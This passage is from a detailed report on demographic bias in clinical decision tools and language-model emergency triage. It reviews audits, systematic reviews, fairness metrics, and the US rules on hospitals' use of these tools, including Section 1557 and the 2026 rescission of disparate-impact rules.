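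Random variation is unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers ran each of the 20 combinations three times, and the gap favoured Black patients in 57 of the 60 runs and was zero in the other three. But every run used the same 120 cases, so the runs are not independent, and a few unusual cases could have influenced all of them. The gap in favour of Black patients seems real for these cases, but its size in another hospital is uncertain.

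The gap would make up for nurses' undertriage of Black patients only if the model moved up the patients whom nurses had underestimated. In the large Kaiser Permanente study, nurses undertriaged about 40 of every 1,000 Black patients, a higher rate than for white patients. Suppose a model moves 50 of those 1,000 patients up a level because of their race, regardless of how ill they are. On average, only two of the 50 would be patients whom a nurse had undertriaged. The other 48 would get a more urgent level than they need, and the patients they overtake would wait longer.

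Wang and colleagues consider the gap a harm because care should depend on what patients need, not on who they are. They add that unnecessary tests and admissions can injure patients and cost money. Their argument is right in principle, although a shift of 0.05 of a level would make little difference to most patients. The findings on GPT-5 are more worrying. Higher urgency came with less advanced testing and much more psychiatric screening, so even a patient who benefits from being seen sooner could be worse off overall.

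Race and sex may also interact. Lee, Shang and colleagues tested combinations of the two in *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025). Young and Matthews report that Lee and Shang's team found that language models were more robust than conventional machine-learning models but still showed demographic preferences in particular clinical situations. In EQUITRIAGE, DeepSeek's bias against women was strongest among Hispanic patients, with 2.79 flips against women for each flip against men, and weakest among Black patients, with 1.92.

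### Stigmatizing details in the record

Real triage notes rarely call attention to a patient's race as these test cases do, but they include other details that can influence a model. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a study by Philip Jarrett and colleagues, published in October 2026, which used records from emergency departments at Stanford and in Boston. The researchers paired patients whose conditions had initially seemed about equally severe and asked three open-source models which patient was more likely to deteriorate. The models performed well above chance. The researchers then added details to the records and asked again.

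Some details made the models worse at identifying the patient in greater danger. Describing patients as frequent visitors or mentioning past psychiatric emergencies had the strongest effects, making the models more likely to give low priority to patients who later became seriously ill. This is stronger evidence of potential harm than a flip rate, because the researchers knew each patient's outcome and could tell when a changed answer was wrong.

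The study also compared neutral descriptions with stigmatizing ones. For example, it paired the neutral "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" with "17 visits in the past 12 months", which differs in content as well as tone. It also paired "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Someone who injected heroin today faces different immediate risks from someone in stable treatment, so a model should sometimes respond differently to the two. A better test of wording would state the same facts in both versions.

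Stigmatizing details could produce racial bias even if the model isn't given the patient's race. If staff write "17 visits" for Black patients and "multiple chronic conditions" for similar white patients, the model will give the Black patients lower priority. Deleting race from the record would not correct this, just as it didn't correct the care-management score. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested 32 such indirect characteristics, each described both positively and negatively, and found that they led to discriminatory triage decisions.

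### Hiding sex and race, and asking for fairness

Young and Matthews tried three changes to the prompt. The table, calculated from their results, shows how many more flips per 100 pairs went against women than against men. A minus sign means more went against men.

| Model | Plain prompt | Told to ignore demographics | Told to reason step by step | Name, age and sex removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
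| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5 | −4.2 | −3.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | −1.8 | −1.0 | −3.4 | −0.3 |

Removing the patient's name, age and sex eliminates the bias in this test by design, because it makes the two versions identical. The small numbers left in the last column show how much this measure varies by chance. Hospitals need to know how much accuracy they would lose. Gemini's agreement with the nurses' triage levels barely fell, from a weighted kappa of 0.60 to 0.58, but Nemotron's dropped from 0.44 to 0.21. Some of the loss probably came from removing age, which doctors need to judge many symptoms.

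Young and Matthews also ran a test that removed the patient's name and sex but kept age, and compared the answers with the original ones. DeepSeek still showed some asymmetry between women and men, and they concluded that age carried part of the bias. This is doubtful, because both versions of each pair have the same age, so age can't reveal which one was the woman. The asymmetry may instead be an effect of removing name and sex.

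A more basic drawback of hiding sex is that it can remove information needed for triage. A young woman with sudden pain low in her abdomen may have an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill her within hours, and a model that isn't given her sex may miss it. EQUITRIAGE excluded sex-linked complaints such as pregnancy and prostate problems from its pairs, so its results don't measure this risk. Leaving out race is less risky because race rarely changes what a triage nurse should do.

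Instructions to be fair had unpredictable effects. They removed about two-thirds of Gemini's bias against women but almost none of DeepSeek's. GPT-4.1 Nano had shown little preference before the instructions, but with them it had a bias against men about as large as DeepSeek's against women. UCSF reports that prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases in Omar's 2025 study. Wang and colleagues asked each copy of a model to recognize its own stereotypes and set them aside, but the instruction widened the racial gap in 17 of 20 combinations. Hospitals can't assume that such an instruction will help without testing it on the model they use.

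Asking for step-by-step reasoning made every model agree less with nurses. Young and Matthews think that listing risk factors one by one leads a model to treat each as a reason for more urgency. With this prompt, Gemini gave level 1 to 93% of patients, so its lack of bias there is not meaningful. That result could also have a technical cause, such as an error in how the researchers' software extracted the level from longer answers. All five models reason at length only when prompted, so the findings may not apply to newer models trained to do so by default.

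Wang and colleagues also tried hiding race only at the last step, when the team combines its answers. This changed the racial gap by no more than about 0.02 of a level and did not consistently reduce it. Race has to be hidden before the first answer because it can already have affected the levels that reach the last step. If three of the five copies have given a Black patient level 2 and would have given a white patient level 3, the last step still receives those level 2 answers even if race is hidden from it.

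### Fine-tuning and pooling

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, by training it further on about 117,000 children's cases labelled with nurses' triage levels and 245 expert-written ones. They tested the model before and after fine-tuning by adding one detail at a time, such as the child's race, insurance or housing, to 352 real children's cases. An added detail changed the model's triage level 16.0% of the time before fine-tuning and 5.3% afterwards.

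The fine-tuned model still responded to real danger signs. When the researchers added that the child was having a seizure, it changed the urgency level of every tested case that wasn't already at or near the most urgent level (100%, compared with 86% for the original model). Fine-tuning had therefore made the model better at distinguishing relevant details from irrelevant ones, rather than just making it ignore anything new.

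Two models were less stable despite their size or medical training. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, changed its level 40.8% of the time, and MedGemma-27B-IT, which Google built for medical use, changed its level 41.2% of the time. Both did this even though the prompt told every model to ignore these details, which is more evidence that such instructions are unreliable. The team dropped another version of MedGemma from the analysis because it gave the same answer in all five repeated runs for fewer than 4% of cases.

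Aljohani and colleagues compared each answer with the answer for the same child with no added detail. In the original model, adding "White" changed the triage level in 15.9% of cases and adding "Non-Hispanic Black" changed it in 19.0%. Most of these changes seem to be reactions to any extra line of text, so the results are weaker evidence of racial bias than the overall figures suggest. After fine-tuning, adding the same labels changed the level in 4.8% and 4.3% of cases. The team didn't test the effect of sex.

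Training on nurses' levels could also pass on the nurses' biases, and this audit would miss any that don't depend on the child's stated race. Fine-tuning also introduced, or failed to remove, at least one worrying tendency. When the prompt stated that a child had arrived during a busy night or weekend, the model gave a less urgent level in 10.5% of cases, although crowding doesn't change how ill a child is.

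Pooling is another option. The software runs every version of a case and combines the answers. If f(x, g) is the level a model gives to a patient with symptoms x and group g, the pooled level for two groups is

F(x) = [f(x, Black) + f(x, white)] / 2.

The patient's own race doesn't appear in F, so it can't affect the result. Wang and colleagues used a more elaborate form, giving each copy of the model on a team a different version of the patient and then having the copies discuss the case. The gap between the copies given the Black and white versions shrank by 67% to 94% when every copy could read all the others' answers, but usually grew when each could read only the previous copy's answer.

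Those percentages measure disagreement within the team. The final decision had no racial gap in any arrangement, because the team made only one decision for each case. Wang and colleagues found that averaging the decisions for each version, or never giving the team the patient's race, also removed the gap with about the same accuracy. Withholding race takes the least computation because it needs only one version of each case. Pooling might be more useful when a record contains indirect clues to race, but the software would have to rewrite those clues convincingly for each version.

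Neither pooling across an attribute nor hiding it works well when the attribute matters medically. For example, averaging the urgency ratings of a woman with a possible ectopic pregnancy and a man with the same pain would make her case look less urgent. Fine-tuning on reliable outcomes is more promising for sex in principle, because a model could learn when sex matters. Aljohani's study hasn't shown that this works, because nurses supplied the labels and the audit left out sex.

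### From written cases to patients

Researchers at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer version of ChatGPT that gives health advice. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls their study the first independent safety evaluation since the product's launch in January 2026. They collected 960 triage recommendations across 21 areas of medicine. Race and gender had no significant effect, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). This is mildly reassuring, but 960 recommendations are too few to rule out differences of one or two percentage points like those in some of the larger audits.

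The product had a more serious problem that affected everyone. It undertriaged 52% of true emergencies, including a dangerous complication of diabetes and the early stages of respiratory failure. When the description played down the symptoms, the odds of a shift towards less urgent advice were almost 12 times as high. This could still harm some groups more than others, even though the product ignores sex and race, if relatives or doctors more often play down the symptoms of women or Black patients.

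The models in EQUITRIAGE also made large errors unrelated to bias. Their triage levels matched the nurses' in only 35% to 44% of cases with the plain prompt, and Gemini assigned level 2 to 78% of the patients whom nurses had rated level 1. The sample contained far more extreme cases than a normal emergency department, so these figures don't predict a model's accuracy in practice. The flip rates come from the same sample, so they don't predict how many women a hospital would undertriage.

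As in the Bordeaux audit, written cases leave out what a nurse can see and hear. That information might correct a model's bias, or add to the bias if the nurse misreads it. Invented cases are even simpler. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the 500 cases in Omar's 2024 study. Two doctors reviewed 200 of them and asked for few changes, but cases with realistic symptoms may still not read like real notes.

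The newest models named in these audits are the three Wong tested in June 2026, cheaper versions chosen because companies are likely to use them in symptom checkers. More capable models have since appeared, but the GPT-5 retest is a reason not to assume they are fairer. A hospital could test its own system by running every version of each case several times, to separate bias from chance, and checking the answers that changed against the patients' outcomes. It would also need to compare nurses' decisions with and without the model's suggestion, since a nurse may reject a bad suggestion for one patient and accept it for another.

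## What systematic reviews find across the literature

The care-management score and the chest X-ray models became well known because researchers found large gaps in them, so they may not be typical. A systematic review looks for every study on a question and applies fixed rules to decide which to include. A scoping review is similar but maps what researchers have studied instead of answering one narrow question. Most of the studies in these reviews report some bias. But nearly all of them tested models on stored records, and teams that find a gap are probably more likely to publish. The reviews therefore can't show how common bias is in the tools hospitals use.

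### How often studies report bias

*Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (Huang, Galal and colleagues, 2022) reviewed how researchers had measured and reduced racial bias in medical machine learning. It found only 12 relevant studies among 635 records. Eight concluded that a model was racially biased, and two concluded that there was no racial bias. The other two tested models that had been corrected for bias but didn't compare them with uncorrected ones.

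The figure for language models is higher. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, searched for studies from January 2018 to July 2024 and report that 22 of 24 found demographic bias. Their results table supports at most 20, because it lists four studies with no significant bias or only minimal bias. They also report racial or ethnic bias in 10 of 11 studies, but the table lists no significant racial bias for three of the 11.

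Many of the 24 studies examined recommendation letters, advice to students, or the adjectives that Spanish-language models use for men and women, which have little to do with patients. Only about four tested how a model diagnoses patients or recommends care. Two of those found racial bias. The other two found none in diagnosis, though in one of them the model recommended urgent care more often to older people. These findings are much more mixed than 22 out of 24, and they are consistent with the uneven results of the later triage audits.

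A count of the studies that "found bias" also doesn't measure how large the bias was. In Omar's review, a difference in reading level between simplified radiology reports counts as much as a model that predicted a death rate of 62% for Black patients and 57% for white patients.

Publication bias probably inflates these counts, as Omar and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 100 teams each test a different model and 40 find a racial gap. If 30 of those 40 teams publish, but only 10 of the other 60 do, a reviewer will see bias in 30 of 40 published studies, or 75%, when the true rate is 40%. Nobody knows the real numbers. Some contrary results are published, however. *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* describes childhood obesity models that performed slightly better for African American patients and patients on Medicaid than for the whole population.

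Reviewers also have to leave out models that nobody checked for bias. Chen and colleagues searched articles from January 2010 to 17 December 2023 for ways to detect or reduce bias in health-record models. They read 117 articles in full and rejected 66 because they had no clear method for either. After all exclusions, 20 studies remained, each with between 555 and more than 600,000 patients. The models in the rejected articles could be more or less biased than those in the review.

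### Algorithms that narrowed a gap

In September 2020 Congress asked the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) to examine whether clinical algorithms contribute to racial disparities. The resulting review, *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health and Healthcare* (Tipton, Leas and colleagues, 2023), covered 58 studies from January 2011 to February 2023. Seventeen of them examined how an algorithm affected disparities.

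| Effect on disparities | Studies | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Continued or widened them | 11 | Scores for rationing intensive care (4), lung cancer screening rules (3), Emergency Severity Index (2), the care-management cost score (1), a model that detects opioid misuse (1) |
| Reduced them | 5 | Prostate cancer calculators (2), kidney allocation rules (1), lung allocation score (1), a stroke-prevention guideline (1) |
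| No effect | 1 | HEART Pathway for chest pain |

The lung allocation score, which ranks patients who need a lung transplant without using race, is the clearest success. Before its introduction, 43.8% of Black patients and 30.8% of white patients died or became too sick for a transplant within three years of joining the waiting list. Afterwards the figures were 14.0% and 13.3%, so the gap fell from 13 percentage points to less than one. Using a common score may have helped by leaving less room for individual judgement, but other changes in care may also have contributed.

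The HEART Pathway sorts emergency patients with chest pain by their risk of a heart attack. After hospitals adopted it, they sent more white and non-white patients home early. Among patients rated low-risk, deaths and heart attacks over the next 30 days did not differ significantly between the two groups.

The totals in the table are only a rough summary of the evidence. Four of the 11 unfavourable studies examined intensive care rationing, often with the same organ-failure score, so they aren't entirely separate cases. In the two studies of the Emergency Severity Index, nurses gave patients of colour less urgent levels, but the researchers couldn't rule out that these patients were less ill. The favourable count is also generous, because it includes prostate cancer calculators that brought a larger net benefit to Black patients at some settings and to white patients at others.

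Tipton and colleagues also report that three of the four algorithms with race as an input reduced disparities. This count could easily mislead because it leaves out the old kidney and lung-function equations. Studies of those equations mainly tested ways to fix them, so the reviewers put them in a separate group of 44 studies on reducing bias (three studies belong to both groups). In 24 of the 44, the fix was to remove an input, usually race. Kidney function was the subject of 21 of the 44, so much of the review's evidence on reducing racial bias comes from that one measurement.

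According to AHRQ's summary, only 7 of the 58 studies in the review used an algorithm to manage real patients or reported what happened to them. The rest estimated what the outcomes would have been. Respiratory Therapy reports that a later version of the review, in Annals of Internal Medicine, covered 63 studies, of which 51 were modelling studies.

### Which forms of bias researchers report

Two reviews counted the forms of bias, using categories that match only approximately. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, 2026) covered 87 records from January 2019 to August 2026 and counted every mechanism of bias they described. Chen and colleagues counted the studies that dealt with each form of bias, and six studies dealt with two forms.

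| Form of bias | Chen and colleagues, 20 studies | Alluhaibi, share of mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit (prejudice already in the data) | 11 (55%) | no such category |
| Selection (who is in the data) | 6 (30%) | 38% |
| Algorithmic | 6 (30%) | 21% |
| Measurement, including wrong labels | 1 (5%) | 19% |
| Confounding | 1 (5%) | no such category |
| Temporal | 1 (5%) | no such category |
| Deployment, feedback, evaluation and reporting | no such category | about 22% |

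Measurement bias looks rare in the health-record studies, yet it explains the care-management score and the pulse oximeter errors. One reason it looks rare is that Chen and colleagues count racial, gender and age bias of any kind as implicit bias, so a cost label that underestimates Black patients' illness could be classified as either implicit or measurement bias. Measurement bias is also much harder to detect than some other forms. It is easy to count the women in a dataset, but to show that a label is wrong, researchers need a second measure of illness, which few datasets have.

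Alluhaibi screened the titles and extracted the data alone, without registering a plan in advance. The 87 records include both original studies and other reviews, so the percentages may count some findings twice.

### Who is studied and who is missing

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, examined 467 papers to find out which patients, diseases and methods researchers had neglected. Race or ethnicity featured in 56% of the papers, sex or gender in 52% and age in 30%. Many studies of race compare only Black and white patients, so other racial groups receive much less attention.

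The table below adds results from the other reviews, including two on narrower subjects, *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* and *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Adolescents' Mental Health Care*.

| Patients | How much research | Reported results | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | The only group compared with white patients in 5 of AHRQ's 17 studies | The opioid-misuse model missed 32% of cases, against 17% in white patients | Tipton and colleagues |
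| Hispanic | Often included | The same model missed 17%, but lung cancer screening rules covered a smaller share of Hispanic than white people | Tipton and colleagues |
| Asian | Sometimes included | Hardly any separate results | Tipton and colleagues |
| Mixed race and other small groups | Combined as "other" or "non-white" in 8 of the 17 studies | The opioid-misuse model missed 33% of cases in the "other" group | Tipton and colleagues |
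| Indigenous | Very little | Suicide prediction brought American Indian and Alaska Native patients less benefit and more risk than white patients | Adolescent mental health review |
| Women | About half of 467 papers consider sex or gender | 15 of 16 language-model studies report gender bias, though most weren't about patient care | Liu and colleagues; Omar and colleagues |
| Race and sex together | 3 of 24 language-model studies | All three report disparities | Omar and colleagues |
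| People with darker skin | 1 of 114 skin-cancer studies gave results for every skin type | AUROC of 0.82 for darker skin and 0.89 for lighter skin in a separate analysis | Skin cancer review; Alluhaibi |

Black patients are the group most often reported as badly served, but researchers also study them most often, so we can't conclude that Indigenous or mixed-race patients are served better. Combining patients into an "other" group can hide opposite errors. For example, a model that overestimates risk in Native Hawaiian patients and underestimates it in Alaska Native patients could look accurate for the two combined. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence in digital health for Indigenous populations*, a 2026 narrative review, advises health services to test tools trained on other populations before using them for Indigenous patients.

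More ordinary tools have similar gaps. *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* (Obra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined all 690 instruments that the medical website MDCalc listed on 17 March 2023. These are mostly short scores that doctors use to diagnose patients or estimate their outlook. Where the original studies reported demographics, 73% of participants were white and 55% were male. Latino people were significantly under-represented compared with the US population. Twenty-five instruments came from studies of one sex only. Most were for conditions such as ovarian cancer, but one was a widely known depression scale.

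Race was an input in only 13 of the instruments (1.9%), so removing it would leave nearly all of them unchanged. Bias can also enter through loss to follow-up. For 177 instruments (26%), developers had to follow patients after their first visit to learn the outcome. The Canadian CT Head Rule's developers, for instance, excluded patients they couldn't reach afterwards. If people without a steady address or phone are harder to reach, such a rule will reflect them less well.

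Obra and colleagues measured the potential for bias but didn't test whether any instrument works worse for one group. Their comparison with the whole US population is also imperfect, because a score for a disease that mostly affects men should come from a study with more men.

Patients outside rich countries are almost entirely missing. Among the instruments' authors, 52% worked in North America and 31% in Europe. The Kruis score for irritable bowel syndrome came from a group with more women than men, which matches the sex ratio of the disease in Western countries, but in Asia men and women have it about equally often. *A scientometric analysis of fairness in health AI literature* found the same skew in fairness research, with white men from high-income countries over-represented as authors across 375 publications.

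### Sixty-three measures of fairness

The final version of *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) lists 63 fairness measures, up from 62 in the earlier version. The reviewers searched literature from January 2014 to October 2024 and drew the measures from 42 papers. Only 19 of the measures were designed for health care.

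Matos and colleagues catalogued 63 fairness measures but didn't count how widely researchers use them, and they excluded the counterfactual measures that most audits of language models rely on. Of the 63, 48 compare a model's predictions with recorded outcomes. These measures are reliable only if the outcomes are a fair record, so they can't reveal a bad label, such as cost used as a stand-in for health need. The other 15 ignore outcomes and compare, for example, what share of each group a model flags. Even a perfectly accurate model can fail that test if a disease is more common in one group. Matos and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a measure partly by whether the labels can be trusted.

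Developers of prominent models seldom use fairness metrics. In November 2023, Rountree and colleagues searched for influential papers on predicting cardiovascular disease (published from 2013 to 2023) and severe COVID-19 (from 2021 to 2023). None of the 23 cardiovascular papers or 22 COVID-19 papers reported a fairness metric. Eight of the 45 presented separate models for women and men, and none presented separate models by race. The search covered only highly cited papers on two diseases, so the result may not hold more widely. The lack of metrics in the COVID-19 papers is still notable, because most of those models were developed after the publicity over the care-management score and their developers had no older methods to preserve.

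Rountree and colleagues also criticise the lack of diversity in the data. In 13 of the 14 cardiovascular papers that reported race or ethnicity, one group made up more than half of the participants. That share is a poor measure of whether a model will work for everyone, since a perfectly representative US sample would also be more than half white. The number of patients in each group matters more. In one of the papers, over 85% of more than 9 million patients were white or had no recorded ethnicity, which could still leave over a million people from other groups.

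Fairness metrics are much more common in papers about fairness. Twelve of the 20 studies in Chen's review used them, but researchers define them so differently that the results are hard to combine. Alluhaibi found sensitivity gaps of 6 to 28 percentage points between groups in two well-known X-ray collections, then tried to calculate an average gap from five studies but couldn't because the studies had defined the gap differently. For example, one team might compare Black patients with white patients, while another compares the best-served group with the worst-served.

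Having so many measures also makes it easier to report that a correction worked. All eight teams in Huang's review that tried to reduce bias succeeded by the measure they had chosen, as did 12 of 15 in Chen's and six of seven in Omar's. These success rates are hard to trust as a guide to practice, because a correction can improve one measure while worsening another, and a team whose correction failed has less reason to publish. In the triage audits, instructing language models to be fair often failed to reduce bias.

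### The same records, and few patients' outcomes

All 467 papers in Liu's review used retrospective data, and 308 of them (66%) used only public datasets. Of the 241 public datasets the team found, only 15 appeared in five or more papers. The most used was MIMIC, which contains records from one Boston hospital. At least 24 papers used its patient tables, and 13 used its X-rays. Another 18 used a set of X-rays from Stanford.

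Public data let other researchers check a result, which is rarely possible with a hospital's private records. But 24 papers on one hospital's patients are evidence from only that hospital. If clerks there often recorded Hispanic patients as white, every paper that compared those groups would contain the same error, and reviewers who count papers would mistake a local problem for a widespread one.

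Few of the models had been used in patient care, though the care-management score was already in wide use. No hospital had deployed any of the models in Chen's review, and only one of the 12 studies in Huang's described a model in routine use. In Alluhaibi's review, 7 of 87 records described checking a model's fairness after hospitals had started using it. AHRQ notes that software vendors, insurers and health systems often keep their algorithms secret, so little is known about how those tools affect different groups. They could be fairer than the research models because companies can afford better data, or less fair because outsiders seldom check them.

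### Weaknesses in the newest reviews

In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues (August 2026) reviewed 27 American studies of medical imaging from 2015 to 2026. They report that several studies found lower sensitivity or more missed disease in minority patients, particularly Black and Hispanic patients, but they give no combined estimate of the gap.

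The review's selection rules list narrative reviews as both eligible and excluded. The team also says it excluded research on children and on AI that doesn't use images, yet the 27 included studies contain one on children's waiting times in emergency departments and one on sepsis prediction. Judging by the team's summaries, only about six of the 27 tested how well a model worked in different racial or other patient groups, and two of those six tested models that predict death without using images. The review adds little to the individual X-ray studies, one of which is among the six.

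*Examining inclusivity* (Marko, Neagu and Anand, 2025) reviews 129 articles on AI and marginalized groups in health and social care, found through a search in June 2023. It sorts the articles into themes such as bias, privacy and regulation, and concludes that unrepresentative data has led to unequal results. It doesn't report how large the differences were or how many articles measured them. Its examples include the care-management score and the kidney equation, so treating the review as further evidence would count those two cases twice.

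## What United States law requires of hospitals that use these tools

Few developers of prominent models have voluntarily measured fairness, so patients depend partly on the checks that the law requires of hospitals. Since May 2025, a federal rule has required nearly every American hospital to look for clinical tools that use race, sex or age and reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. The rule was still in force in early December 2026, but the government has weakened related rules. In July 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) stopped treating unintended racial harm as a violation of Title VI, the main federal law against racial discrimination in health care. From 28 December, health-record companies will no longer have to disclose how they built and tested their predictive tools.

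### Which organisations the rule covers

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act (2010) bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024) implements this ban. It covers organisations that receive HHS funding, HHS itself, and the insurance marketplaces set up under the act. Hospitals that take Medicare or Medicaid patients must therefore comply, as must insurers that receive federal subsidies. HHS also decided that payments from Medicare Part B, which covers doctor visits, count as federal funding, so the rule applies even to doctors with no other federal income.

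Section 1557 holds a hospital responsible for a discriminatory score that it bought from someone else. A company that only sells software to hospitals usually falls outside the Section 1557 rule. The FDA's draft oximeter guidance, by contrast, is for manufacturers.

### The three parts of section 92.210

Section 92.210 of the regulation deals with "patient care decision support tools". HHS defines these as any method, automated or not, that a covered organisation uses to support clinical decisions. That includes a paper flowchart, an equation for estimating kidney function, a language model, and an insurer's software for judging whether a treatment is medically necessary. Some commenters on the draft wanted the section to cover billing and budgeting software too, but HHS limited it to tools that affect patients' care.

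The section has three parts:

1. A covered organisation must not discriminate through its use of these tools.
2. It must make reasonable efforts, on an ongoing basis, to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
3. For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from using it.

HHS proposed only the ban in 2022 and added the other two duties in the final rule. The ban took effect on 5 July 2024, and hospitals had until 1 May 2025 to start meeting the other two duties.

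The table applies the wording of the second part to some of the tools already described.

| Tool | Race, sex or age among its inputs | Must the hospital identify it and reduce the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 kidney equation | Race, sex and age | Yes |
| Care-management cost score | Sex and age | Yes |
| MELD 3.0 liver score | Sex | Yes |
| TriageGO | Age | Yes |
| SOFA organ-failure score | None | Probably not |
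| Chest X-ray classifier | None (pixels only) | Probably not |

Most clinical models use age or sex, so the second part covers most of them, including the cost score, which uses age but not race. The third part refers to the risk of discrimination in general. On a literal reading, a hospital that identified the cost score because it uses age would also have to consider the score's effect on Black patients. HHS could instead read the duty as applying only to the characteristic that the tool uses as an input.

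The two exceptions in the table show that a test based on inputs can miss biased tools. SOFA does not use race but underestimated Black patients' chances of survival, and some X-ray models missed more disease in Black patients. A lawyer could argue that an X-ray "measures" race because a model can recognise race from it, but that stretches the wording. A hospital probably has no duty to look for bias in such tools, although the general ban on discrimination still applies.

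Section 92.210 also doesn't define "reasonable efforts", require an audit or set a limit on differences between groups. A model can be calibrated for every group and still miss ill women more often than ill men, so a hospital defending the model and a patient's lawyer challenging it could both be right. The section doesn't specify which standard applies.

### What the courts left in place

A federal court in Mississippi blocked parts of the regulation in July 2024 and struck them down on 22 October 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*. It struck them down only to the extent that they treated discrimination based on gender identity as sex discrimination. A June 2026 Federal Register notice lists every affected provision. Section 92.210 is not on the list, and the notice confirms that the other provisions remain in force. HHS said the same day that it would keep enforcing the protections for race,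 age and disability, and the remaining protections for sex.

A woman can therefore still complain to HHS that a hospital's triage software disadvantages women. A transgender man who objects to the sex a hospital used to calculate his liver score would have a harder time, because HHS says it will no longer investigate complaints under the voided provisions.

It is unclear whether HHS has ever enforced section 92.210 against a hospital. The department does use Section 1557 for other purposes. HHS (2026) announced in September that Duke University's medical school had violated both Section 1557 and Title VI in its admissions.

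### Unlawful effects without intent

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. For decades, HHS's regulations applied this ban to practices with a discriminatory effect, known as disparate impact, as well as those with a discriminatory purpose. For example, a clinic that took bookings only through a smartphone app might have a disparate impact if its Black patients were less likely than other patients to have smartphones, even if nobody there had thought about race.

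Under the usual test, the agency first had to show that a practice harmed one racial group disproportionately. The organisation could then defend itself by showing that the practice was needed for a legitimate purpose, unless another practice would have served that purpose about as well with less harm.

On 23 July 2026 HHS announced a rule that removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. It argued mainly that Title VI itself bans only intentional discrimination, so the regulations had gone beyond the law, and that the old provisions encouraged organisations to balance their results by race to avoid investigation. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, but only as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination.

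The change followed a similar rule from the Department of Justice (2025), which also cited constitutional concerns and the cost of compliance. Patients cannot sue to enforce Title VI's disparate-impact regulations themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals have no right to do so. The National Law Review notes that, after *Sandoval*, nobody can pursue this kind of liability in court. Only federal agencies could still enforce the regulations.

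The National Health Law Program, which advocates for low-income patients, had objected to the Justice Department's rule. In *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections*, it argued that discriminatory effects in health care will be harder to identify, prevent and remedy without a disparate impact standard, and complained that the public had no opportunity to comment. HHS also issued its rule without notice and comment, and put it into effect immediately, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

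### The cost score before and after July 2026

The change matters a lot for a tool that never uses race, such as the care-management score. Before July 2026, HHS would have had a strong case against a hospital that used the score. HHS could have shown harm, the first step, because Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The hospital could have replied that it needed the score to find patients likely to have expensive emergencies. For the third step, a less harmful alternative, HHS could have pointed to the model that Obermeyer and colleagues trained to predict chronic conditions. That model was almost as good at finding those patients, and it selected far more Black patients.

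Under the new rule, HHS would have to show that the hospital or insurer meant to disadvantage Black patients. There is no sign of that in this case, since the manufacturer had ordinary commercial reasons for predicting cost. Knowing about the disparity probably wouldn't be enough, because American courts generally require proof that someone chose a practice because of its effect on a group, not merely despite it. A hospital could read the study and keep the score because replacing it was expensive without discriminating intentionally.

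Section 92.210 may offer more protection, because its duties to identify tools and reduce risk don't depend on intent. A hospital could break the rule simply by never checking which of its tools use age or sex. However, Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination, and the means of enforcing it, from Title VI. HHS may now interpret "risk of discrimination" to mean only the risk of intentional discrimination. If so, the duty to reduce risk would require little of a hospital using a race-blind score.

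HHS's worry about racial balancing has some basis, because some gaps between groups appear even when nothing is wrong with a model, and a hospital afraid of an investigation might set a separate threshold for each race. But the old test allowed a hospital to justify such a gap, and the cost score was repaired without racial balancing. The worry is therefore a better reason to apply the test carefully than to abolish it.

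The change could also affect which fixes hospitals choose. A hospital could correct a race-blind score by adding race, or by raising SOFA cutoffs for Black patients as Miller and colleagues did in their analysis. Both methods deliberately treat patients differently by race, which now looks legally riskier than leaving the error in place. Changing the label or replacing a faulty measurement avoids this problem, although the hospital would still need to compare results by race to see whether the fix worked.

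### Disclosure by health-record companies

A hospital usually has to rely on a commercial tool's maker to find out whether the tool uses race or sex. In January 2024 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that certifies health-record software, issued a rule, HTI-1, that applied to predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts, supplied with certified software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's programmes for sharing health data, so most of the market had to comply.

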